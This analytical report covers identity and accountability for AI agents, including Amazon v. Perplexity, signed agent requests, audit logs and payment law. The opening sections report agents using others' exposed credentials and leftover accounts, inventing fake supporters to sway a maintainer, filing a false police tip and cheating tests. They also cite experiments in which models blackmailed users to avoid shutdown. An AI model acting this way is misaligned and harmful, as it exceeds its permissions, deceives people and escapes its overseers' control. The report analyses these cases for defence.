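Some existing remedies also apply to agents. Companies often require one person to prepare a payment and another to approve it, so that neither can pay a false invoice alone. The same rule would limit an agent, as long as it can't approve its own work from a second account. The GitHub maintainer was a check of this kind, and the agent responded by inventing supporters. Monitoring also helped in both July incidents. AISI noticed data leaving through Tor, and OpenAI noticed unusual identity-related calls on 19 July.

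OpenAI had received an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. A company can make the same mistake with a trusted employee when their odd behaviour seems to have an innocent explanation.

Agents differ from human insiders in motive. Insider programmes look for signs such as debts, grievances or an approaching resignation, and they rely on people's fear of dismissal or prosecution. OpenAI and AISI both attribute what happened to the pursuit of an assigned task. Alice's agent would look up Ben's password for the same reason it looks up a purchase order, which is to complete its task. The law does not deter it either. In Pennsylvania, knowingly giving the police false information is a misdemeanour, but The Indian Express points out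 that the statute refers to "a person".

Some experiments have produced behaviour that looks more like disloyalty. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes constructed scenarios in which agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. These results are a reason not to assume that every overreaching agent is just too eager to finish its task. But they don't explain the July incidents. The developers and outside investigators had the transcripts of those incidents and found that the agents were trying to solve a test or cheat on it.

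### What the cases show about frequency

None of these cases shows how often this happens in ordinary use. The AISI runs come closest to giving a rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were in one run, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must have involved Mythos 5. That is 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, compared with 1 of 35, or 3%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in a combined 44 runs. But the runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. AISI also says most of the activity came from one agent's sustained effort.

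Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four hacking tests in which models had gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is one in 120 million, or about one 25-millionth of the Mythos 5 rate at AISI. The rates can't be compared directly, because AISI counted runs of a hard hacking challenge with the internet open, while Anthropic's total presumably includes many transcripts in which the model had no opportunity to do anything similar. A search can also miss cases. Anthropic didn't find the fourth case, from January, until August, and its October report added milder ones.

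Safeguards make a large difference too. OpenAI built a new test after the incident and found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. OpenAI measured this itself, but the direction of the effect is plausible. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic likewise says that its released models have filters that block prohibited hacking in real time, and that some outside testers' versions lack these filters. Such filters look for things like malware and would be unlikely to block a model from filling in a form.

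The behaviour also occurs outside hacking tests. In May, an OpenAI agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it used a Hugging Face user's exposed token to look for the file. The agent had normal internet access through OpenAI's own tool and no instruction to attack anything. The murder tip came from a request for example tasks. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's October cases came from internal use, not tests. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but the laboratories found most of their cases by reading transcripts. A company that doesn't keep or search its agents' transcripts could easily miss an agent that logged in once with a colleague's password.

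### Kantara's case for a separate framework

The Kantara Initiative, a non-profit that assesses digital identity services, argues that these risks need their own framework. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports on a webinar by John Fiske, who chairs Kantara's discussion group on identity risk. The group had planned to extend its Digital Identity Risk Universe, a list of risks over the life of a digital credential, to cover agents, but concluded that agents differ too much from people and needed a separate list.

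Fiske points out that developers can create agents without any standard process for issuing credentials. Agents have no fixed location, may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and can multiply by copying, as in the Hugging Face incident, where about 1,200 agents were on the message board and around 700 were in the attack. These properties distinguish agents from people but not from services, because ordinary programs also have no fixed location, and companies have run short-lived copies of them for years, using workload identities designed for the purpose.

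The particular risks on Kantara's list fare better against the 2026 cases:

| Risk on Kantara's list | What happened |
|---|---|
| An identity outlives the agent that used it | Agents at AISI reused accounts left by earlier agents, and agents at OpenAI regained administrator access with a signing key that others had left in storage |
| Someone exploits a dormant credential | OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face tokens that their owners had left exposed |
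| An agent's abilities grow while the trust in it stays the same ("identity drift") | AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough |
| An agent presents itself as a human user | An agent at AISI invented contributors on GitHub, and Claude wrote to the police as a witness |

Fiske considers the last of these one of the biggest risks and gives the Hugging Face attack as an example. The example is weak because the agents there used tokens that people had created for their software, and using such a token does little to suggest that a person is typing. The GitHub case would have supported his point better, since the agent there tried to make a maintainer believe he was dealing with several people.

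Others think less of this is new. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, says that apart from who the attacker was, the Hugging Face report could describe any breach of the past decade. NIST says many of the identity problems with agents have troubled the field for decades. They are largely right about the means of attack. Companies should have been removing exposed tokens and replacing old keys before agents existed, and doing so would have made the July attack harder.

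But GitGuardian's comparison leaves out who the attacker is, which is what has changed. Companies have always had to consider who might steal their software's keys, and now they also have to consider which keys the software itself might steal, from their own systems and from strangers. Frameworks for people cover theft by insiders, and frameworks for services cover software, but neither was written for software that steals. Kantara's case for a separate list of controls is therefore reasonable, even though most of them would be familiar.

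A list organised around the life of a credential still does not easily cover the murder tip, because the model used no credential that anyone could have issued, limited or revoked. The Philadelphia police had no relationship with Anthropic and no say in how it ran its tests. Only Anthropic could have prevented the submission. It has since moved some of its tests offline and restricted its models' access to the web.

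## Agents that browse websites as their users

Claude needed no account to send the Philadelphia police a false tip, because they accept tips from anyone. When a browser agent works where Alice has already logged in, its requests are more convincing because they come from a genuine customer's session. Alice has usually asked for the agent's help, but the website can't detect that she is using an agent, and several of its defences rely on her doing the clicking herself.

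### What the website receives

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former member of Mozilla's staff, describes how these browsers work. The browser engine fetches and displays pages, as in any browser. A second program, the harness, passes the contents of the page to a language model, which usually runs on the provider's servers, and carries out the model's replies. If Alice asks such an agent to approve the €4,200 invoice, the following happens:

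1. The harness sends the model her instruction and the page, as text or as a screenshot.
2. The model replies with an action, such as a click on "approve".
3. The browser engine performs the click, builds a request and attaches Alice's session cookie.
4. The accounting system carries out the request and returns a new page, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

The request in the third step would look roughly like this:

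```http
POST /invoices/4821/approve HTTP/1.1
Host: accounting.example
Cookie: session=9f2c61d07ab3e845
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh) Chrome/149.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

amount=4200&page_check=71be04
```

If Alice clicked the button herself, her browser would send the same lines. The "page_check" value, which defends against cross-site request forgery, doesn't stop the agent because the agent loaded the accounting system's own page.

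The agent doesn't appear in any of these lines. The cookie was issued when Alice herself logged in, and nobody asked the login server for a token with an actor claim. The browser could add a header indicating that an agent was clicking, but basic web standards don't require one, and a website would have little reason to trust it.

Browser agents also bypass the limits built into programming interfaces. A company that publishes an interface chooses which calls to offer, registers the developers who use it, and can give each developer a scope and a quota. In a web session, the agent can do whatever Alice can do by clicking, so it has all 60 of her permissions. Amazon offers its affiliates an interface to its catalogue but, according to Educated Guesswork, forbids them to build apps that "emulate Amazon's own shopping app functionality". A browser agent can do much of what such an app would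 do, and it doesn't need the interface.

How closely the agent resembles Alice depends on what it shares with her. In a clean browser with none of her cookies or passwords, it is just another visitor. If it shares them all, it is "basically the user". Even then, the browser attaches them, so the model never has to receive them. Meta similarly claims that Muse, the personal assistant it launched in September 2026, "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If so, Muse should be less likely to paste a password into a web form, which one of Okta's test agents did. But the website still receives Alice's session, and the agent can use everything in it.

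### Defences that presume a person

Agents weaken fraud scoring most, because it depends on telling customers from machines. Suppose a hypothetical shop has a million logged-in sessions a day, and thieves run 1,000 of them with scripts on stolen accounts. The shop's alarm looks for machine-like behaviour. It catches 90% of the scripts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the human customers' sessions, so about 15% of the sessions it flags are thieves'. If customers then use agents for 50,000 of their sessions, and the alarm flags 80% of those, the thieves' share falls to about 2%. The same problem affects fraud scoring generally when it treats machine-like behaviour as a sign of theft.

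| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves' scripts flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Human customers flagged | 4,995 | 4,745 |
| Customers' agents flagged | 0 | 40,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 15% | 2% |

The shop could make the alarm less sensitive, but it would then miss more thieves. Or it could keep blocking everything the alarm flags and lose 40,000 willing buyers a day. If it knew which sessions came from customers' agents, it could score them separately.

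Rate limits have a similar weakness. A shop can limit requests from each account or network address, but an agent on Alice's own computer shares both with her. If 10,000 customers' agents each check a price once a minute, each account's traffic looks modest, but the shop receives about 167 requests a second. If the agents used a programming interface instead, the shop could set one limit for the company that makes them.

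Many sites also ask visitors to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. A capable model may solve it, or the agent may ask Alice to solve it and then carry on. If Alice solves it, her solution shows only that a person was present for those few seconds.

Consent screens are designed for a person to read. An agent may click "I agree" on a subscription without telling Alice that the subscription renews every year. A browser agent in Alice's session could also click "allow" when another program requests access through OAuth. That program would then hold a properly issued token with its own identifier and a narrow scope, and Alice might not know that the token exists.

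### Amazon's complaint about Comet

The best-documented dispute over agents that browse websites as their users is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant. Comet runs on the user's computer, but according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the Assistant sends screenshots of Amazon's pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

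Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), set out the company's complaints against Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter dated 31 October 2025. He writes that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, much like an agent using a shared service account. Customers could have trouble returning goods that they had not bought through their own accounts. He says Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies had agreed terms.

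In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's agent working inside customers' own accounts and asked Perplexity to identify it. According to Kaba, Perplexity refused, so Amazon put up a technical block. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that bypassed it. Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop presenting Comet as Google Chrome, identify its agents, and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do in the store.

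Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The complaint alleges that Perplexity's agent "covertly poses as a human customer", puts customers' data at risk and deprives them of the personalised shopping that Amazon designed. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Amazon compared Perplexity to a trespasser who uses "code rather than a lockpick", and that Perplexity replied by accusing Amazon of "bullying" and of using legal threats to block innovation.

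The claim about Chrome is weaker evidence of concealment than it sounds. It refers to the User-Agent header, which every browser sends and can set to any value. Many sites read this header and withhold features from browsers they don't recognise, so makers of new browsers copy the headers of established ones. Chrome's own header includes the names Mozilla and Safari for the same reason. Comet is built on the same open-source code as Chrome, and Educated Guesswork points out that other browsers also send Chrome's header. A header with the name "Comet" would not have shown Amazon whether the Assistant or the user was shopping, because people also shop in Comet by hand. Amazon needed a signal that changed when the Assistant took over. The new version released within a day of the block is better evidence of concealment, if Amazon describes it correctly.

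### The injunction and the appeal

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a court decides the case. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the hacking laws and, as Mondaq reports, ordered it to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held a company liable for entering Facebook's computers after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop. By that reasoning, Perplexity could not rely on a customer's permission once Amazon had withdrawn its own. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction while it heard Perplexity's appeal.

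Perplexity argued that its computers had never accessed Amazon's. Amazon sent its pages to the customer's browser, the Assistant read them there, and the screenshots went to Perplexity separately. Perplexity compared the Assistant to autofill, which enters a saved address on the user's behalf and which nobody would call an intrusion. In public, it claimed more broadly that people have a right to "choose whatever AI they want" and, by implication, to let it do what they may do themselves. Amazon replied that autofill doesn't control which page opens next, whereas Perplexity's servers were directing the Assistant through the store.

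The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity on 4 August. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access, and the court reasoned mainly that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The customer using the tool was therefore the person who accessed Amazon. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused, because Amazon's theory could have made ordinary customers criminals for using an agent. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, adds that sending instructions from its servers did not give Perplexity enough control to be the one gaining access.

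The court thus attributed the access to the customer, just as Amazon's servers do when they receive her cookie. But it limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in this law and on these facts, and didn't hold that an agent has all its user's rights. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways and noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms bind the customer, and Eric Goldman, the law professor on whose blog McCarthy's article appeared, asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users if Amazon brings claims against them instead.

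On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint, which Constantin describes as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. In the complaint, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

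At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That would be consistent with the appeal ruling, since employees are people and can gain access in the sense of the CFAA. On 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). These claims could succeed if Amazon proves its facts, which it has not yet had to do.

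### Disclosure and refusal

Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and wants to be free to turn them away. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which ask restaurants whether they want to take part. According to Kaba, knowing which requests come from an agent lets Amazon watch for security problems, restrict an agent that behaves badly and raise the matter with its maker. Judging by the fraud figures above, undisclosed agents also make it harder to protect customers who don't use them.

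Agent makers and many of their users expect sites that can recognise agents to block them, for reasons that have little to do with safety. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity called Amazon's lawsuit a "bald attempt" to keep out agents that "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon. Sellers pay Amazon to put their products high in its search results, but an agent can ignore the paid places and rank products by what the customer asked for. Educated Guesswork also cites the principle, long held by browser makers, that a browser should serve its user when her wishes conflict with the site's, for example by blocking advertisements or reading a page aloud. Mozilla joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity, and the American Civil Liberties Union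 filed another.

Hendrickson's comparison fits Perplexity's earlier scheme better than Comet. A delivery app is a separate business dealing with the restaurant, as Perplexity was when it ordered through accounts it managed. Comet's Assistant uses the customer's own account to do things she is already allowed to do. Amazon's security argument also has limits. Educated Guesswork argues that prompt injection in Comet is no worse for Amazon's customers than a serious bug in any browser, and Amazon doesn't sue browser makers over those bugs. But a browser maker can usually fix a bug permanently, while developers still have no complete defence against prompt injection.

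The security argument supports disclosure more strongly than it supports a ban on all agents. Amazon's conduct also gives agent makers good reason to worry. On 20 September 2026 it began blocking Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself, seems to capture and store customers' credentials, and bypasses the store's personalisation. The first two complaints are about security, but the third could apply even to a perfectly secure agent that identified itself.

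### An economic case for a limited right

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) treat the dispute as a question of who should control how people use accounts they already have. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let software use her privileges for her. She must be able to revoke this authority, and the software must act as her representative, not as a new account holder, and may do only what she may do herself. The right would not cover software that defeats puzzles meant for humans, ignores rate limits or overrides access controls.

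One model of agents that browse websites as their users has a user, an agent maker and a platform. Each spends money before the three bargain over the value they create together. They can't contract for this spending in advance, and it is worth much less outside the relationship. Bargaining gives each party its Shapley value, which is the average value it adds over every order in which the three could join. Automated use may also harm others.

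A simplified example with invented figures shows how control affects the result. Suppose an agent for a shop would create €120 million of value and cost its maker €45 million to build.

- If the platform can veto the agent, there is no value until all three take part. Whoever joins last adds the whole €120 million, and each party is last in two of the six possible orders, so each receives €40 million. The maker would lose €5 million and doesn't build the agent.
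- If the user decides, she and the maker can create, say, €90 million without the platform's help. The platform adds €30 million when it joins last and nothing otherwise, so it receives €10 million, and the other two receive €55 million each. The maker builds the agent. But it has no reason to spend a further €8 million on safety that would spare other people €30 million of harm.
- If the law protects only certified agents, and certification requires the safety work, the maker spends €53 million and still receives €55 million. It builds the safer agent.

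Zhang and Xu favour this last arrangement, which they call certified delegation. Platforms could refuse uncertified agents, but could not refuse certified ones merely because they are automated. Amazon would get the disclosure it wants but lose part of its right to refuse agents. Perplexity would have to stop hiding its agent to get access.

The result in this example is sensitive to the amounts assumed. If the safety work cost €15 million, the maker would need €60 million and would not build the agent, so a demanding standard could have the same effect as a veto. If unsafe agents caused €80 million of harm, leaving the choice to users would be worse than having no agent. Zhang and Xu accept that the best rule varies in this way, and that platforms have a stronger case where an account exposes other people's private information, as on a social network. Their simulations illustrate the model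 and don't estimate the costs of any real dispute.

The case against the veto depends heavily on the assumption about contracts. If Amazon could offer agent makers binding ten-year terms, the makers could invest without fearing a later block, and the law would have less to correct. Certification also needs someone who can test agents reliably, and the earlier evidence on prompt injection suggests this would be hard.

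### Signed requests with Web Bot Auth

Any such scheme requires an agent to identify itself in a way that others can't copy, which rules out the User-Agent header. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, uses digital signatures instead. The agent's operator signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

1. The operator, here the fictional company at agent.example, creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own website.
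2. Before the agent sends a request, the operator's software signs a short text that includes the name of the receiving website, the operator's address, and the times when the signature starts and stops being valid.
3. The software adds the signature to the request in three headers. They sit beside the ordinary ones, including Alice's cookie.

```http
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent");
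  created=1791367200;expires=1791367260;
  keyid="poqkLGiym";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:K2qGT5srn2OGbOIDzQ6kYT:
```

4. The website reads the operator's address, fetches the public key from it (or uses a stored copy) and finds the one that "keyid" names.
5. It checks that the signature matches the text and hasn't expired. In this example the signature is valid for one minute.
6. It applies its own rules for that operator, such as a separate rate limit, a lower spending limit or a refusal.

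A thief can write "agent.example" in a header but can't produce the signature without the private key. The signed text contains the website's name, so another site that receives the request can't reuse the signature at Amazon. A thief who copied the whole request could send it again to the same site within the minute, unless the operator included a number that works only once.

The signature identifies only the operator. Suppose a shop receives a signed request with Alice's session cookie and an order for a €900 laptop. The shop can be fairly sure that agent.example's software sent the request and that the session belongs to Alice's account. It doesn't know whether Alice asked for a laptop, whether she set a limit of €500, or whether text on a product page led the agent to order it. The signature in the example doesn't cover the order. The operator could sign that as well, but this would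 only show what its agent sent. Evidence of Alice's decision would have to come from Alice, for instance as a signed purchase mandate that states what the agent may buy.

Signing requests with a private key suits agents whose browsers run on the operator's servers, because the key can stay there. Perplexity's Comet browser, however, runs on users' computers. If every copy contained the same private key, someone would soon extract it and could sign any request with it. Perplexity would have to give each device its own key or sign the requests on its servers. Either way, it would have to make sure that only requests resulting from the agent's actions were signed, not those resulting from the user's.

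OpenAI began signing the requests of ChatGPT's browsing agent in 2025, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, checks such signatures. Adoption is still voluntary, and operators have a reason not to sign if they expect a signature to get their agents blocked. Even a very large company launched a shopping agent, Muse, in September 2026 that doesn't identify itself, according to a complaint from Amazon, the biggest shop it visited.

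### Catching agents that don't identify themselves

A website that receives no signature has to guess whether a visitor is an agent from its behaviour, such as the speed of the clicks, the movements of the pointer and small differences in how the browser responds. The network address also reveals an agent that runs in a data centre. An agent on Alice's laptop uses her address and device, so only its behaviour can reveal it.

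Amazon has detected agents browsing as its customers at least twice. It recognised Comet's agent in August 2025 although the browser presented itself as Chrome, and in September 2026 customers who sent Muse to the store began seeing a notice about "an unauthorized AI agent". Neither case gives a detection rate. To calculate one, Amazon would need to know how many agents it had missed, which appear in its logs as people. It would also need to know how many people it had mistaken for agents, such as customers who navigate by keyboard or use a screen reader.

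Researchers could measure both errors by sending known agents and human volunteers through the same site and counting how many of each it blocked. They would have to repeat the test often because, according to Amazon, Perplexity got past the first block in less than a day.

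## Who is answerable when the log shows only the user

When Amazon fails to detect an agent, its logs attribute the agent's actions to the customer. The same confusion becomes serious for Alice's company when money goes missing. Suppose its accounting system pays €9,000 to a supplier that nobody in the finance team recognises. The auditor has to find out who made the payment, whether it broke a rule, and whether the person responsible could deny it.

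Attribution links an action to whoever performed it. Accountability goes further, and *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. Non-repudiation requires evidence strong enough that the person can't credibly deny the action.

Knowing who made a payment, being able to prove it, and being able to hold someone responsible for it are different things, and a company can have one without the others. If a colleague watched Alice click "approve", the company knows she made the payment, but she can still deny it, and the auditor then has only the colleague's word against hers. If Alice lent out her password against the rules, the company can hold her responsible for a payment that someone else made.

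### One payment in four logs

The four arrangements for handling invoices would produce the log entries below. The "sub" field names the account whose rights the request used, and "act" is the actor claim. In this example, the agent runs in Alice's browser when it acts as her, and the company has set no lower payment limit for the agent.

```text
Alice acts herself
2026-10-07T09:14:22Z sub=alice session=7be1 ip=10.4.2.17
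  action=payment.approve invoice=5177 eur=9000

The agent acts as Alice
2026-10-07T09:14:22Z sub=alice session=7be1 ip=10.4.2.17
  action=payment.approve invoice=5177 eur=9000

The agent uses a shared service account
2026-10-07T09:14:22Z sub=svc-invoices token=c20a ip=10.4.8.3
  action=payment.approve invoice=5177 eur=9000

The agent acts by delegation
2026-10-07T09:14:22Z sub=alice act=invoice-agent token=e95d ip=10.4.8.3
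  action=payment.approve invoice=5177 eur=9000
```

If nobody has stolen a credential, the auditor can learn the following from each entry.

| Question | Alice, or the agent as Alice | Shared service account | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose permissions did the payment use? | Alice's | The service account's | Alice's, within the token's scope |
| Did a person or the agent send the request? | Unknown | The agent, if no other program uses the account | The agent |
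| Which clerk was it for? | Alice | Unknown | Alice |
| Did that clerk want this payment? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| What had the agent read beforehand? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The first two entries are identical, so they share a column. Once an agent can use Alice's session, any entry under her name might be the agent's, so the log is also weaker evidence about the payments she did make.

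The OpenID Foundation says this happened at the private equity firms and insurers its members described, where it defeated internal controls and the audits that regulators require. The members didn't describe an investigation that failed for this reason.

The accounting system's log is rarely the only evidence, so the foundation's further claim that investigators cannot determine whether the person or the agent was responsible is too strong. The agent's provider may have kept a transcript, the laptop may have recorded which programs were running, and Alice may have been in a meeting at 09:14. But the company may not control this evidence, and some of it comes from an interested party. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) requires that researchers not hold the key that signs their experimental records, since they could otherwise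 sign anything. Likewise, if the company blames the agent's provider for the payment, a transcript that the provider wrote and signed is weak evidence in the provider's favour.

### What made the agent pay

The delegation entry correctly names the agent as the sender of the payment, but something else may have caused the agent to send it. Nian and colleagues describe responsibility as a chain that often runs from the user through an agent, a skill (an add-on for a particular job) and a tool to an outside service. In their example, one agent hands a task to a second, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log records only the second agent's call, so an auditor can't see that another agent started the task or that the skill was chosen during the task.

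Something similar could explain the €9,000. Suppose the invoice agent looked up the supplier's account number using a skill that consulted a database an attacker had altered. Someone who read only the payment log would blame the agent. Nested actor claims could identify every agent in the chain, but not the database.

The log may also omit what happened before the successful attempt. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or got around it.

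They also show how a single missing field can defeat an audit. Let π be a rule, F the set of fields needed to check it, and L the log. If some field in F is missing from every entry that could help to decide the matter, then

π(L) = ⊥,

where ⊥ means that the log can't show whether anyone broke the rule. Suppose the company requires Alice's prior approval for any payment above €5,000 by an agent. To check this, the auditor needs the amount, the actor and the approval. The entry for the agent acting as Alice has only the amount. The delegation entry has the amount and the actor but still lacks the approval, and a million more entries in the same format wouldn't supply it. Nian and colleagues admit that this "is not a deep result", but it has a practical consequence. The company has to decide which rules it wants to check before it designs the log.

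Better records don't have to slow agents down much. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But even a complete record shows only the order of events. A transcript might show that the agent read a hidden instruction and then made a payment, but the agent might have made the payment anyway. To find out, an auditor would have to run the task many times with and without the instruction and compare the results, because an agent can behave differently each time.

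### How an agent can hide a thief

An odd payment can be investigated only if someone notices it. The OpenID Foundation warns that hijacked accounts are harder to find when agents use people's credentials, because an alarm that compares Alice's account with its past activity treats the agent's usual behavior as normal, along with hers.

Suppose the accounting system raises an alarm when an account's approvals for the day exceed its daily average by more than three standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much the number of approvals varies from day to day.

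| | Alice alone | Alice and the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average approvals a day | 30 | 200 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 60 |
| Alarm above | 45 | 380 |
| Payments a thief could add on an average day | 15 | 180 |
| Most the thief could take at €10,000 each | €150,000 | €1,800,000 |

On an average day, a thief can hide up to 3σ extra actions, so the limit depends on how much the account's activity varies, not how busy it is. If an agent approved exactly 170 invoices every day, a thief could hide no more than in Alice's activity alone. But an agent's workload varies with its user's requests, and any retries of failed steps make it vary more.

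Alarms for logins from unfamiliar places also become less reliable. If the agent runs on its provider's servers, the company gets used to seeing Alice log in from her office and a distant data centre within the same minute. A thief who rents a server in that data centre may look like the agent.

Alice and the agent also share a rate limit. If the company raises it so that the agent can work quickly, a thief with Alice's cookie gets the higher limit too. If the company leaves it alone, the agent can use up her allowance. The OpenID Foundation describes attacks in which planted text sends an agent into an endless loop of calls, and the user whose identity it borrowed loses service. If the agent had its own identity, it would exhaust only its own allowance, and the alarm on Alice's account would keep its threshold of 45. The foundation doesn't report how often agents have hidden a takeover,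 and such cases would be hard to count because the agent's activity conceals them.

### Where the 28% figure comes from

Only 28% of organisations can reliably trace agent actions "back to a human sponsor across all environments", according to Strata, which sells identity software. Strata paid the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, to carry out the survey that produced this figure.

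The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) words this differently in its own announcement, reporting that 28% can trace agent actions "to a human or system". A company that can trace a payment to a shared service account, but not to any of its eight clerks, could truthfully answer yes. The share that can find a human sponsor may therefore be lower than 28%, and the survey doesn't show how much lower.

The survey ran online in September and October 2025 and received 285 responses from IT and security professionals, so 28% is about 80 people. The announcement doesn't describe a random sample, which at that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Strata helped write the questionnaire, though the alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

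The full breakdown is less alarming than the headline figure. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), another 46% could trace actions in some environments, 9% couldn't trace them at all, and 16% were unsure. Many respondents may also have had little to trace. Only 40% of organisations had agents in production, while 31% were running pilots or tests, according to the Alliance's survey report, *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026).

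A separate survey addresses impersonation more directly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organizations couldn't clearly tell human activity from agent activity. Both surveys record what professionals believe about their own systems. A better test would be to give each company ten past payments and count how many it could trace correctly.

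### Whose act it is in law

To an auditor, "attribution" means establishing whether Alice or her agent sent the request. The law generally treats the agent as a tool, so lawyers use the word to mean identifying the person responsible for what the agent did.

Nearly every U.S. state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act. Any relevant evidence can show this, including evidence about a security procedure. Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, allows the parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract with each other even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did.

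The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), from the UN body for international trade law, takes a similar approach, though it has legal force only where a state enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, it attributes an automated system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. The accompanying guide lists factors that may identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Between the company and its supplier, that person would presumably be the company, since Alice used the agent on its behalf.

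The model law covers only contracts, and UNCITRAL separates attribution from both authentication and liability. The law identifies whose act a purchase was, but other rules determine who bears the loss. The law also does not affect any claim the user has against the company that supplied the agent.

### Whether the payment was authorized

Payment law applies different tests to different payments. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, summarises the American rules. The European entry in the table describes the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which dates from 2015 and doesn't mention AI agents.

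| Payment | When it binds the payer |
|---|---|
| US consumer's bank transfer or debit payment (Regulation E) | The law presumes authorization if she gave an agent her credentials to make payments, even if it went beyond what she intended |
| US consumer's credit card payment (Regulation Z) | Whoever started it had actual, implied or apparent authority |
| US business payment or any wire transfer (Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code) | In general, if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, even if nobody authorized the payment |
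| EU payment | She consented in the form agreed with her bank |

Goodwin considers it "largely settled" that, between user and bank, a user who hands over her credentials is responsible until she tells the bank that she has withdrawn permission. But after discussions with banks, technology companies and consumer advocates, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for American retail banks, concluded that existing consumer protections have "an uncertain application" to payments by agents.

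The text of Regulation E gives the association some support. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, defines an unauthorized transfer as one that "a person other than the consumer" initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. A "person" must be a human being or an organisation, so software can't be one. If an agent pays the wrong account, the initiator could be the consumer who set it to work, the company that runs it or an attacker who manipulated it. The definition doesn't determine which, and that may determine who bears the loss.

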